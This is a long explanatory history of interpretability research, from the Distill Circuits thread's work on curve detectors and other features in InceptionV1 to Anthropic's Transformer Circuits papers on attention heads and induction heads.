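# The Distill Circuits thread and its authors, from OpenAI's Clarity team to Anthropic

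## The Clarity team, Distill and the plan to reverse engineer one network

The online journal Distill published the Circuits thread, a series of nine articles about the inner workings of a neural network, between March 2020 and April 2021. Most of its authors worked on OpenAI's Clarity team, a group led by Chris Olah that studied interpretability, or how trained networks arrive at their outputs. They concentrated on a single image classifier, InceptionV1, which has about 10,000 neurons. They wanted to see what a small group could learn by going through the network neuron by neuron, working out what each one responds to and how it connects to the rest. This was unusual, because most interpretability research at the time looked for simple explanations of a whole network's behaviour. Researchers still use much of the thread's vocabulary in what they now call mechanistic interpretability, the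 attempt to explain networks by reverse engineering their internal computation.

### Neurons, weights and feature visualization

A neuron in such a network multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results, and passes on the total if it is positive or zero if it is negative. The earlier neuron excites the later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. Training sets the weights automatically, adjusting them repeatedly until the network gives the right labels to a large collection of photographs. InceptionV1 was trained on ImageNet, whose labels include about a hundred kinds of dog, so much of the network deals with dogs.

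InceptionV1 is also a convolutional network, so it applies the same neuron at every position in the image. The connection between two neurons is therefore a small grid of weights, often five by five, with one weight for each relative position. One early layer has 256 neurons, so understanding a neuron in the next layer with a five-by-five window can mean interpreting 25 × 256 = 6,400 weights.

*Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) compares the task to reverse engineering a compiled computer program, where the weights are the machine instructions and the neurons are roughly the variables. A reader learns very little from an instruction that adds one unknown variable to another, so the variables have to be understood first. Olah's slides for the 2020 computer-vision conference CVPR, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, split the job into two "not at all easy steps":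 understand all the neurons, then understand the weights between them.

For the first step, the team had a tool that some members had developed at Google. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert showed how to produce a picture of what a neuron responds to. The method starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to make one chosen neuron fire more strongly. Google released the software, a library called Lucid, alongside *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018).

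Everything in the optimised image is there because it made the neuron fire more, which is not true of a photograph. Olah's slides give the example of a neuron that fires for photographs of dog heads. From the photographs alone, it is impossible to tell whether the neuron detects heads, snouts or a kind of fur that grows only on heads. The optimised image contained a snout, eyes and fur arranged roughly like a head, which suggests that the neuron detects dog heads. But the method finds only the stimulus that makes a neuron fire most. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) points out that a neuron could also respond weakly to something quite different, so the team went back to ordinary photographs as a check.

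### Three claims, and why the authors called them speculative

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, opened the thread with three claims:

1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. A feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in one layer (often just a single neuron), and researchers can rigorously study and understand it.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, and researchers can rigorously study and understand those too.
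3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks. The authors called this universality.

They labelled all three speculative and took as their precedent three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839: that the cell is the basic unit of living things, that it is both a distinct entity and a building block of organisms, and that cells form much as crystals do. The first two survive in modern biology, but the third was badly wrong. Olah and his co-authors thought it was worth stating a strong version of an idea even at the risk that it would prove wrong, as Schwann's third claim did.

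The first claim was in dispute when Olah and colleagues made it. Some researchers took meaningful neurons almost for granted, while others had evidence that image networks rely mostly on texture, or that neurons which looked interpretable had been misread. Olah and colleagues answered with examples and with the "thousands of hours" they had spent studying individual neurons. The main obstacle they reported was polysemantic neurons, which respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and its feature visualization contains whiskers, furry legs and shiny bodywork with no common element. Such neurons make the weights much harder to read, because a single connection between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible relationships. Olah and colleagues suspected that the cause was what they called superposition,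 in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several of them. They got the idea from a circuit in which a car feature seemed to disappear into dog detectors.

According to Olah's slides, the team understood about 3,000 of the network's 10,000 neurons "quite well", with coverage of around 80% in the early layers. This is the team's own estimate, and the early layers are easier to understand because they are close to the pixels and contain simpler features.

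The most elaborate example *Zoom In* gave for the second claim was a circuit for recognising dog heads. Over three layers, the network has two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, and each inhibits the other. A later neuron combines the two and responds to a dog's head facing either way. A cruder detector for any jumble of eyes, fur and snout could have worked, and *Zoom In* expresses some surprise that training found the more orderly solution.

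The team also took shortcuts when reading circuits. Voss and colleagues explained that they generally looked at the largest weights and did not know how much the many small ones mattered. To follow a connection across several layers, they multiplied the weights together and ignored the step that turns negative totals into zero, which can give misleading results. For example, some neurons detect the boundary of an object whether the fine texture is on the left or on the right. Fine texture both excites and inhibits these neurons, depending on the context, but the two effects cancel when the weights are multiplied, so the texture appears to have no effect.

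Universality had the weakest evidence, which Olah and colleagues called anecdotal: they had seen a couple of simple features recur in several networks. Within a year, Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) had somewhat better evidence. Their paper, *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, studied neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth, blurry areas on the other, a pattern that often marks the edge of an object in focus. Nobody on the team had expected such a feature, but they found it in three other networks as well, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers. In the other networks whose weights they analysed, the detectors were built from the same two components, one for high frequencies and one for low. This is decent support for universality in early vision, but it leaves open whether features such as dog heads and cars also recur across networks.

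If that third claim held, researchers could hope for a "periodic table" of visual features that would carry over from one network to the next. Otherwise, they could still study circuits, but they would have to pick a few socially important models and hope that those models did not change every year.

### Interpretability as a natural science

Olah and colleagues also had a view about what should count as a good result in interpretability. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn described fields that have not yet agreed on what they study or how to judge it, and they thought interpretability fitted that description uncomfortably well. Researchers from machine learning wanted benchmarks, while those from human–computer interaction wanted user studies. Both approaches measure whether an explanation is useful to somebody, which doesn't establish that it is true.

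Their alternative was to treat a network as a biologist treats an organism, making empirical claims about it that could turn out to be false. Claims about a whole network are hard to state precisely, let alone test, but anyone who understands a circuit of a dozen features should be able to predict what will happen when they edit its weights. In one such test, which Olah reported in his slides, the team removed the detector for right-facing heads and necks from the dog-head circuit, and the network began to misclassify animals that faced right. The other test he cited was to write the weights for the curve detectors by hand and see whether the result behaved like the original.

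The argument is good, but the authors acknowledged that statements about circuits are much smaller in scope than statements about what a model does. They hoped that, with enough effort, the large statements could be broken down into small ones, but the thread never did this for the whole of InceptionV1. In the thread's last article, *Weight Banding*, Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021) counted the small scale of circuits among the approach's major limitations. They also doubted whether interpretability had yet led to any significant improvement in network design.

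### Who did what

The articles include unusually detailed notes on who contributed what, with regular warnings that the contributions are hard to separate. According to the notes in *Zoom In*, Olah made the first attempts to explain neurons through their weights in 2018 and built tools for this. Gabriel Goh extended the work and found that negative weights were used to make a neuron more specialised, which was the first known circuit motif (a pattern that recurs across circuits). Nick Cammarata then worked on much larger and deeper circuits, studied curve detectors in detail and introduced the comparison with systems biology, the source of the term "motif". Ludwig Schubert analysed the high-low frequency detectors. Michael Petrov, Shan Carter, Schubert and Cammarata built the infrastructure. Olah wrote most of the essay's text.

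The tools contributed more to the research than a credit line suggests. *Branch Specialization* (Voss et al., 2021) reports that Olah noticed branch specialization only because an early version of Schubert's Microscope made it easy to browse a layer's neurons. Schubert first took weight banding, a striped pattern in the last layer's weights, for a bug. Petrov then ran the systematic experiments on when it occurs.

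Chelsea Voss, also at OpenAI, joined as an author in the later articles. She wrote *Branch Specialization* from an initial draft by Olah, wrote *High-Low Frequency Detectors* with Schubert and ran some of its experiments, and prepared *Visualizing Weights* for publication. Two authors, Ben Egan and Swee Kiat Lim, came from outside the team. They wrote a version of the code for *Visualizing Weights* in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library.

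### The thread as a publishing experiment

An analysis of one circuit is too small for a normal machine-learning paper, so Distill tried a format it called a thread, a collection of short, exploratory articles that would appear over time with critical commentary from experts in neighbouring fields. Discussion took place in an open channel on Distill's Slack (a group-chat service), where anyone could propose an article. People who had already written articles for the thread decided what to include, which made them its main check on quality. An uninvolved editor stepped in only if they disagreed.

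By the time of his CVPR talk, Olah counted more than 300 members in the channel, about 20 of them active, and about ten researchers at several institutions with circuits projects under way. There were multiple unpublished drafts. Membership had passed 600 by January 2021, according to Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*. The nine articles that came out were these:

- *Zoom In*, 10 March 2020: the three claims and the case for studying circuits.
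- *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, 2020: a catalogue of the 1,056 neurons in the first five layers, sorted into families.
- *Curve Detectors*, 2020: tests of whether one family of neurons really detects curves.
- *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 8 December 2020: rotated, mirrored and rescaled copies of the same feature, with weights to match.
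- *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, 27 January 2021: an unexpected feature, how it works and where else it occurs.
- *Curve Circuits*, 30 January 2021: how the network builds its curve detectors, and a handmade replacement.
- *Visualizing Weights*, 4 February 2021: the team's methods for reading weights.
- *Branch Specialization*, 5 April 2021: the tendency of related neurons to gather in one branch when a layer splits into several.
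- *Weight Banding*, 8 April 2021: the striped weights in the final layer and the design choices that produce them.

This is less than the authors had planned. They announced three articles on curves and published two. *Zoom In* promised an in-depth article on the dog-head circuit, including tests that edited its weights, but the circuit appeared only as a brief example in the article on equivariance. The missing article matters because the dog-head circuit was the best candidate for showing that the method worked on something more abstract than curves and textures. Researchers at other institutions also didn't publish any circuits articles of their own in the thread.

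Outside commentary included a response to *Branch Specialization* by Matthew Nolan and Ian Hawes, neuroscientists at the University of Edinburgh. They were struck that specialised regions had formed without region-specific instructions, whereas many neuroscientists would expect areas of the neocortex to need their own developmental mechanisms. They noted major differences between brains and artificial networks, but their comment was friendly and fell short of the critical scrutiny that the format had invited.

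### Distill's hiatus

On 2 July 2021, less than three months after *Weight Banding* was published, Distill (2021) announced a one-year hiatus that might become indefinite. Olah, Cammarata, Sam Greydanus and Janelle Tam drafted the notice. The editors were volunteers, and several had burned out. On early articles, they had often spent 50 hours or more improving a submission, and then had to accept or reject the work of the person they had been mentoring.

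The editors had also stopped believing in the original reason for the journal, which was that a formal venue would win academic credit for interactive articles and explanations. After four years they concluded that open-minded institutions took good work seriously wherever it appeared, and that having a journal did not persuade conservative ones. The obstacles for authors were the great effort such articles take and the rare mix of scientific and design skill they require.

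Another of their reasons was the complaint that Distill published too much by its own editors. The editors admitted that they had held back several of their own articles to avoid the appearance of corruption. Wikipedia's *Distill (journal)* lists three editors, including Olah and Carter, who were both authors in the Circuits thread. In the notice, the editors recommended that most researchers publish on their own websites, as Olah later did at Anthropic. They allowed existing threads to keep adding articles, but the Circuits thread stayed at nine.

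## Curve detectors, the thread's most complete result

Layer mixed3b of InceptionV1 contains ten neurons that respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at its own orientation. The Clarity team studied these curve detectors more thoroughly than anything else in the network. The choice was partly tactical. Most researchers accepted that image networks contain edge detectors, but many doubted that they contain detectors for ears or cars, and curves fall somewhere between the two. Curves are also easy to draw by computer, and mixed3b is close enough to the pixels that a patient person can trace every connection back to the input. The team expected the job to take a week, but it took months.

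Olah and colleagues give seven lines of evidence that the neurons detect curves. Four come from how the neurons respond to images, and three come from the weights.

### What the neurons respond to

When the team used feature visualization on a curve detector, they always got a curve, even when they rewarded the procedure for producing varied images. Many of the photographs that most excite neuron 379, the one the team examined most closely, are of clocks, so judging by the photographs alone, it could be a clock detector. The feature visualization results make that unlikely, though the neuron might still respond more weakly to something other than curves.

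To look for weaker responses, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing how strongly neuron 379 had fired for each. He used four labels: curve, imperfect curve, unrelated image, and curve more than 45 degrees away from the neuron's preferred orientation. The neuron fired strongly for clear curves and more weakly for imperfect ones, while curves facing the wrong way inhibited it.

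The evidence is less clear when the neuron fires weakly. Neuron 379 fires in only about 11% of cases, usually weakly, and Cammarata saw no curve in many of those images. The images he labelled as curves or imperfect curves account for 55% of the neuron's output, with each image weighted by how strongly the neuron fired. The team blamed labelling errors and noise for the rest. When they visualised which earlier neurons were making 379 fire, they found faint curves that Cammarata had missed. He could plausibly have missed them, since hours of looking at curves had given him afterimages. But many of the neurons that feed a curve detector also respond to curves and lines, so a picture of their activity will tend to look curved, and the check isn't fully independent.

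For more control, the team drew curves at many orientations and radii, with and without colour and filling. Some of these simple drawings excited the neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their average. Colour and brightness made little difference. Sharp angles produced a weaker response, which grew as the team rounded off the corner. This is evidence against the idea that the neurons respond to any shape pointing the right way, though synthetic images can only rule out alternatives that someone thinks to draw. The drawings also exposed a weakness, since barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could shift a neuron's response by several standard deviations.

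In the remaining behavioural test, joint tuning, the team rotated photographs that excited one curve detector. As that neuron's response faded, the neuron with the next orientation began to fire, so the neurons evidently detect rotated versions of the same thing. According to Olah and colleagues, together they cover the full circle, but the team's own plots had two large gaps in the range of orientations and some smaller ones.

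### How the circuit works

The network builds its curve detectors in stages. Edge filters near the input feed rough line detectors, which feed better line detectors and early curve detectors. These then feed the curve detectors in mixed3b.

The early curve detectors are in the previous layer, mixed3a. They are less selective and also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way. A 5×5 grid of weights links each of them to each curve detector in mixed3b. When the two neurons respond most strongly to similar orientations, the positive weights form an arc in the shape of the later neuron's curve, surrounded by weights that are zero or slightly negative.

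Suppose a photograph contains a curve in the right place. The early detector fires at each point along the curve, each response is multiplied by a positive weight, and the total is large. A curve in the wrong place lines up with few positive weights. If the early detector is tuned to the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative, so a curve facing the wrong way lowers the total and the later neuron doesn't fire. This would explain why the weak response to opposite curves is present in mixed3a and gone by mixed3b.

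The finer detail fits too. When two neurons prefer slightly different orientations, the positive weights are often stronger at the end of the arc where the early detector is better aligned, and the pattern of weights rotates with the later neuron's orientation. The grids are a simplification, though, because InceptionV1 performs this step as two operations, which the team merged by multiplying their weights, its usual shortcut.

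The weights provide evidence that no set of test images can, because a second, unrelated cause of firing should leave a trace in them. The team found no such trace among the large weights, but the many small weights were still unexplained, so a rare or weak second cause remains possible.

Olah and colleagues then looked at which later neurons use the curve detectors. They found neurons for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature, connected to the detectors in the arrangement one would expect. The response to curves is therefore unlikely to be an accident with no function in the network, though the connections don't show how much the network's final answers depend on these detectors.

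### Setting the weights by hand

The seventh test was to write a curve detector from scratch. Olah built the first version and Cammarata expanded it for *Curve Circuits*. The circuit behind the ten neurons has around 50,000 parameters. The team set the replacement weights using their understanding of the algorithm, without referring to the trained values.

The ten detectors are nearly rotated copies of one another, as are many of the line and edge detectors that feed them. This cuts the amount to understand by a factor of about fifty, so nobody has to think about 50,000 numbers one at a time.

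The authors compared the handmade neurons with the originals on synthetic curves and found that the handmade neurons approximated the originals across a range of radii and orientations. This is a demanding test, because producing working weights from an explanation alone is much harder than coming up with a plausible explanation for weights one has already seen.

The handmade version lost robustness to colour and texture. This is a substantial loss because the team counted that robustness as part of being a curve detector, and variation in colour and texture is probably much of what makes curves hard to find in photographs. The experiment is good evidence for the team's account of the geometry, in which lines and small curves combine into larger curves, but much weaker evidence that the team understood how the network processes real images.

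### The missing orientations

The team partly explained the gaps in the family by pointing to "double curve" detectors, also in mixed3b, which respond to curves at two very different orientations and cover some of the missing angles. But a neuron with two preferred orientations looks polysemantic.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, returned to the problem with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned list. For mixed3b, the list had eight features for every neuron it covered. Gorton first had to correct a PyTorch copy of InceptionV1 because a small error in one normalisation step had significantly changed the network's behaviour.

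Using the team's synthetic curves, Gorton found some features that closely matched the known curve detectors and others that filled several of the gaps. One double curve neuron split mainly into a curve detector for each of its two orientations and a leftover double curve feature. When Gorton trained more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on using many features at once, the leftover feature shrank and the two curve detectors grew, which suggests that the leftover feature was an artefact of the method.

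Gorton's examples suggest that the network represents curves at more orientations than the ten neurons cover, as the team's general picture would predict. But it represents some of these orientations with combinations of neurons, which a neuron-by-neuron search could not find. The team's list of features was therefore incomplete even in the part of the network they knew best. Gorton did not attempt a systematic survey.

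### Do other networks, or brains, have the same features?

Olah and colleagues showed both curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They had also seen a couple of low-level features recur in InceptionV3, in plain convolutional networks they trained from scratch, and in models trained on the scene dataset Places365 instead of ImageNet.

They were right to call this evidence anecdotal, because two neurons can fire for nearly the same images and still detect different things, as a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies might. To establish universality, researchers would have to characterise a feature carefully in many models and then show that the same weights build it in each. The team's missing third article on curves was meant to make such a comparison.

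Curve detectors also respond to short lines at right angles to the curve, like the teeth of a comb. The team saw this "combing" in many models, including ones trained on Places365, and had several possible explanations but didn't favour any of them. Combing is more persuasive than the curves themselves because nobody would have thought to look for it, so it is harder to attribute to researchers finding what they expected.

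Independent evidence for curves also came from an earlier paper, *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* (Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair, 2018), which tested single units of an image classifier as a physiologist would test neurons in an animal. Many units were selective for the curvature of a boundary, wherever it appeared, much like neurons in V4, an area of the macaque visual cortex. This supports the universality of the feature but doesn't show that similar circuits produce it.

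High-low frequency detectors could provide a stronger test of universality than curve detectors, because the team had found them in artificial networks first, whereas biologists already knew of neurons that respond to curves. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that later finding such a feature in a brain would be extremely strong evidence for universality, and some neuroscientists had told them that high-low frequency detectors were a candidate.

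*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a confirmation. The researchers showed mice 5,100 photographs while recording thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex, and trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's response. They then used the network to generate 20 images per neuron that differed as much as possible but should all excite it strongly, a procedure much like feature visualization. When the same mice saw these images, the neurons responded on average 75% as strongly as they did to their single best image, compared with a predicted 85%.

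Many of the neurons divide their patch of the visual field in two. One part responds to a particular texture and tolerates shifts in its position, while the other requires a fixed pattern. In about 77% of the neurons analysed, the texture part preferred finer detail than the fixed part. The researchers also filled the outlines of birds and their backgrounds with striped patterns and looked for the image that would excite each neuron most. For 99% of the neurons, that image contained a boundary, and for 39% the two sides differed only in how fine the stripes were.

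The mouse neurons do resemble high-low frequency detectors, as Ding and colleagues pointed out. But they set out to map what the neurons tolerate, and did not test a prediction from the Circuits thread. They ran the striped-bird experiment on their predictive network, not on the mice. Their main discovery, the difference in tolerance between the two halves, has no known counterpart in the artificial detectors. The comparison also came from a group with a prior connection to the thread, since one of Ding's coauthors, Sophia Sanborn, had discussed links to neuroscience with Olah's team before *Zoom In* came out.

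The claim also became more cautious. The abstract of the preprint, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2025), suggested that "universal visual representations" govern both biological and artificial systems. The journal version suggested only that the two may share this kind of boundary detection. The later wording fits the evidence better, because the parallel is encouraging but covers only one early visual feature, and there is nothing comparable for dog heads or cars.

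### Structures larger than a circuit

Ten neurons are a very small part of the network, so the team looked for larger patterns that would let them understand many neurons at once, and described three.

Equivariance, the repetition of a feature in transformed copies, has the clearest practical value because it allowed the fiftyfold saving in the curve circuit.

The curve features are an example of branch specialization. According to *Branch Specialization*, all 30 of the curve-related features in mixed3b are in one branch, which has 96 of the layer's 480 neurons. If features were distributed at random, the probability of this would be less than 1 in 10²⁰. Neurons in that branch also respond to the largest area of the image, which could explain why the curves are there regardless of branching. The authors replied that the equivalent branch in the previous layer has no curves and specialises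 in colour.

Gorton later found that the separation is less clean than a count of neurons implies. In an autoencoder trained on the whole of mixed3b, even the feature most concentrated on the curve branch had only about 80% of its positive weight there, and many features seemed to be spread across several branches. Still, the features most concentrated on the curve branch were disproportionately curve detectors. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) continued this work and concluded that understanding the network on a "zoomed out scale" would take more research.

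The stripes of weight banding seem to preserve some information about vertical position that the network would otherwise lose when it averages over the whole image. When the team trained a network on images rotated 90 degrees, the stripes rotated too.

### Objections and what has happened since

The team picked curve detectors because they were promising, so success with them is a poor guide to the other neurons. But the team argued in 2020 that none of the seven tests is specific to curves, and that they could have applied all of them, with some changes, to high-low frequency detectors. They also thought most neuron families needed far less work, since a feature visualization and a set of photographs were usually enough to understand the basics.

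One of the team's examples shows how a quick look at a neuron can mislead. A neuron in the next layer, mixed4a, seemed to be a curve detector with confusing responses at two other angles. Photographs showed that it was responding to the rims of cups and pans seen from an angle. The team acknowledged that whether to call it a curve detector or a tilted-circle detector was partly subjective.

Readers were worried about the small weights as early as 2020. In an online discussion of *Zoom In* that year, one feared that researchers would become very good at telling stories about 95% of a network's weights while missing something important in the other 5%. Another suggested rebuilding the part that researchers understand and measuring how much performance the network loses. The handmade curve circuit was a small version of this test, and its trouble with colour and texture suggests that what the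 simple story leaves out matters.

Researchers have since found ways to measure how many connections a feature needs. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) describes a method that scores connections by their importance to a single feature and removes the rest, which can produce circuit diagrams like Cammarata's automatically. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* applied a similar method to the 1,000 output categories of AlexNet. A median of 5% of the connections reached 85% of the full network's score on a measure of how well the reduced circuit could replace the original. Most connections therefore contribute little to any one category, which supports the practice of reading only the large weights. However, the missing 15% of the score is not trivial, and the experiment did not examine curve detectors.

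Another reader in 2020 saw residual networks as evidence against the whole programme. In a residual network, each block of layers adds its output to a running total, and some of these networks are more than a hundred layers deep. The reader thought this looked more like a continuous "massaging" of the data than a sequence of steps a person could follow. Olah and colleagues had already found both of their early-vision families in a 50-layer residual network. In 2021, *Branch Specialization* added that the blocks of very deep residual networks typically specialise, as if they were parallel branches, but it also predicted that the running total would be unusually polysemantic. Depth and residual connections evidently don't prevent meaningful features from forming, though they may well make single neurons a worse place to look for them.

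In 2023 Robert Geirhos and colleagues challenged the reliability of feature visualization. They built networks whose visualizations showed arbitrary pictures, unrelated to how the neurons behaved on ordinary photographs. They also found that unmanipulated networks process the optimized images very differently from natural ones.

Olah discussed the limits of the method in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk he gave after the Circuits thread had ended. He said that in the team's comparison with a computer program, the pictures are only variable names. They suggest what a neuron does and provide some causal evidence, but they aren't conclusive. He said that anyone who wants to be confident has to investigate as thoroughly as the team did with curves.

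That defence is reasonable for the curve detectors, where the evidence would hold up without feature visualization. It is weaker for the thousands of other neurons the team believed it understood, because few of them received nearly as much scrutiny.

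## Where the authors went, and the Transformer Circuits work at Anthropic

Chris Olah left OpenAI in 2020, before the last five of the thread's nine articles came out, and co-founded Anthropic the following year. He had joined Google Brain as an intern in 2015, become a research scientist there, and moved to OpenAI in 2018 to lead its interpretability team. As of late 2026 he is still at Anthropic. Press coverage usually describes him as leading its interpretability work, but he also speaks for the company on broader questions. In May 2026 he spoke at the Vatican's presentation of Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, where he called for outside moral oversight of the AI industry.

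Shan Carter, who made interactive graphics at The New York Times before he joined Google Brain, also went to Anthropic. He co-wrote *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's 2023 paper on sparse autoencoders.

Several of the others stayed at OpenAI. Nick Cammarata and Gabriel Goh co-wrote a 2023 study there in which GPT-4 wrote descriptions of the neurons in an older language model, GPT-2, and Goh worked on OpenAI's own sparse autoencoders in 2024. Goh and Chelsea Voss also co-wrote the paper on the first DALL·E image generator, and OpenAI credited both of them and Michael Petrov in its 2023 report on GPT-4. Ludwig Schubert is harder to trace. He co-wrote the thread's final articles in April 2021 but isn't listed on Anthropic's first transformer paper that December. Author lists don't show where Goh, Petrov, Voss and Schubert work in late 2026.

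Cammarata has since moved to Goodfire, an interpretability start-up. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, his work there particularly interested OpenAI's chief executive during talks between the two companies.

All seven worked together on one more large study, which Distill published in March 2021 outside the Circuits thread. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, by Goh, Cammarata and colleagues, examined CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with their captions. One of its neurons fires for a photograph of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. This concept is much more abstract than a curve. The finding also led the team to a weakness in CLIP, which classified an apple as an iPod when they stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on it. The study is good evidence that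 single neurons can respond to an idea in several forms, but it showed much less than the curve articles about how the weights produce such a response.

### A company site in place of a journal

Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread opened in December 2021, five months after Distill's hiatus began. *Transformer Circuits*, an online post about the launch, quotes the team on its attempt to turn language models into programs that people can understand: "Inspired by the Distill Circuits Thread, we're going to try." The team released a set of explanatory videos with the first paper.

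They kept much of the older thread's form. The new thread collects papers and short notes on one site, with interactive diagrams and statements of who contributed what. Some of the early papers also included comments and replications from invited outsiders. The main change was that Anthropic published everything itself. Distill had let anyone propose an article in an open channel, at least in principle, whereas one company's team produced the new thread.

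The team also used the site to publish small results. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates May 2023* (2023), they described some items as minor points they would probably never write a paper about. They still use the format. Anthropic's October *Circuits Updates* (2026) asks readers to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Its one item improves a tool for reading the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. Such notes are useful to other specialists, but they don't deserve as much weight as the curve experiments.

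### One layer of attention heads

The site's first paper was *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). A transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. For each token it keeps a vector, a list of numbers. Every layer reads from these vectors and adds its results to them. Elhage and colleagues call this running total the residual stream.

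In a transformer, MLP layers contain neurons much like those in InceptionV1 and process each token's vector separately. Attention layers contain attention heads, which move information between tokens. A head compares the current token with earlier ones, assigns each a weight, and copies information from them in proportion to those weights. Convolutional networks have nothing like attention heads, so the Clarity team's methods did not carry over directly.

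Elhage and colleagues removed the MLP layers, partly to isolate the new problem and partly because they had made much less progress on MLPs. They called this "a major weakness of our work". They also left out smaller details, such as the steps that rescale the vectors.

The simplest case has no layers. A matrix W_E turns the current token into a vector, and a matrix W_U turns that vector into a score for every possible next token. Such a model can only learn which tokens tend to follow which, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

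Adding one layer of attention heads gives a model with three stages: embed the tokens, add the output of the heads, and convert the result into scores. Elhage and colleagues wrote these stages as a product and multiplied it out into a sum:

T = Id ⊗ W_U W_E + Σ_h A^h ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h W_E)

The symbols have these meanings:

- T is the whole model, which takes the tokens of a text and gives scores for the next token at each position.
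- W_E and W_U are the two matrices from the model with no layers.
- ⊗ combines two operations. The one on its left mixes information between positions in the text, and the one on its right transforms the vector at each position.
- Id is the identity, which here means that no information moves between positions.
- Σ_h is a sum over all the heads, with h standing for one head.
- A^h is the attention pattern of head h, a table of how much each position takes from itself and from every earlier position.
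- W_OV^h is the product of two matrices, W_V, which selects what the head copies, and W_O, which writes it into the vector at the destination.

The first term is therefore the model with no layers again. Each of the other terms is one head's contribution, and the contributions add together.

The attention pattern has a formula too: A^h = softmax(tᵀ W_Eᵀ W_QK^h W_E t). Here t is the text as a list of tokens, and the raised ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns. Softmax turns scores into positive weights that add to one. W_QK^h combines the matrix that computes a "query" from the current token with the one that computes a "key" from each token it might attend to, and a high score means that the query and key match.

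Each head thus amounts to two tables, each with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The QK circuit, W_Eᵀ W_QK^h W_E, determines where the head attends. The OV circuit, W_U W_OV^h W_E, determines how attending to a given token changes the scores for possible next tokens. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has around 2.5 billion entries.

The Clarity team had also multiplied weights together across layers, but in InceptionV1 they had to ignore the step that turns negative totals into zero. The residual stream of these simplified models has no equivalent step, so the calculation is exact once the attention patterns are held fixed.

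The team could find three-token patterns by looking for large entries in the tables. For example, one head raises the score of "mind" after "keep" and, some words later, "in". The same head may also handle "keep … at bay". But the QK table only pairs "keep" with "in" and "at", and the OV table only pairs "keep" with "mind" and "bay". Neither table records which preposition goes with which ending, so the head must also raise the scores of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". This mistake would be baffling to someone who saw only the model's outputs, but it is fully explained by the weights. The team did not measure how much such errors hurt the model's performance.

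Most heads copied, meaning they raised the score of a token that had already appeared. By the team's measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model did this significantly. The measure checks whether the OV table's eigenvalues are positive, which roughly means that groups of tokens raise their own scores. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that this doesn't prove a head copies, because a table can pass even if some tokens lower their own scores.

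"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" qualifies its claim to understand the one-layer model by comparing that understanding to knowing how to query a large database. The algorithm is no longer a mystery, but the model contains far too much information for anyone to hold in their head.

### How two heads continue a pattern

With a second layer, one head can use what another has written. In the small model that Elhage and colleagues analysed, this happened in essentially one way, and the result was what they called an induction head. Suppose that a text contains "A B", then other words, then "A" again:

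1. A head in the first layer attends from each token to the one before it. At B, it adds to B's vector the information that the previous token was A.
2. At the second A, a head in the second layer computes its query from A. The key at B contains the information that A came before, so the two match and the head attends to B.
3. The head's OV circuit copies what it attends to, which raises the score of B as the next token.

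A single layer can't do this, because its heads compare only the tokens themselves and have no information about what came before each one. Elhage and colleagues call the arrangement K-composition, because the first head's output goes into the second head's keys. When they expanded the formula for the second head's attention scores, K-composition appeared as a term of the form Id ⊗ A^prev ⊗ W. Id leaves the query where it is, A^prev (the first head's attention pattern) shifts the keys by one token, and W gives a high score when the two tokens are the same.

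The team examined texts including the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book. The tokenizer splits "Dursley" into fragments, so once the name has appeared, an induction head can use that earlier occurrence to complete it the next time. Because a familiar paragraph is a weak test, the team then gave the model a sequence of random tokens, repeated three times. Knowing which words usually go together doesn't help there, but the induction heads still attended to the right places.

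The weights supported this account. Induction requires the QK circuit to match identical tokens and the OV circuit to copy them, and every induction head scored extremely high on the eigenvalue measure for both. The team considered whether this was circular, since they had picked out these heads for their strong K-composition. They answered, convincingly, that strong composition could just as well have come with negative eigenvalues. They later corrected their diagram of which heads compose because of a bug in a library they had written.

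The explanation of induction heads resembles that of the curve circuit, in that it covers both the behaviour and the weights that produce it. It is arguably cleaner, because random tokens remove the confusing background that photographs always contain. It also has some bearing on universality, since Elhage and colleagues reported that large language models form many induction heads too, built from the same combination of two heads.

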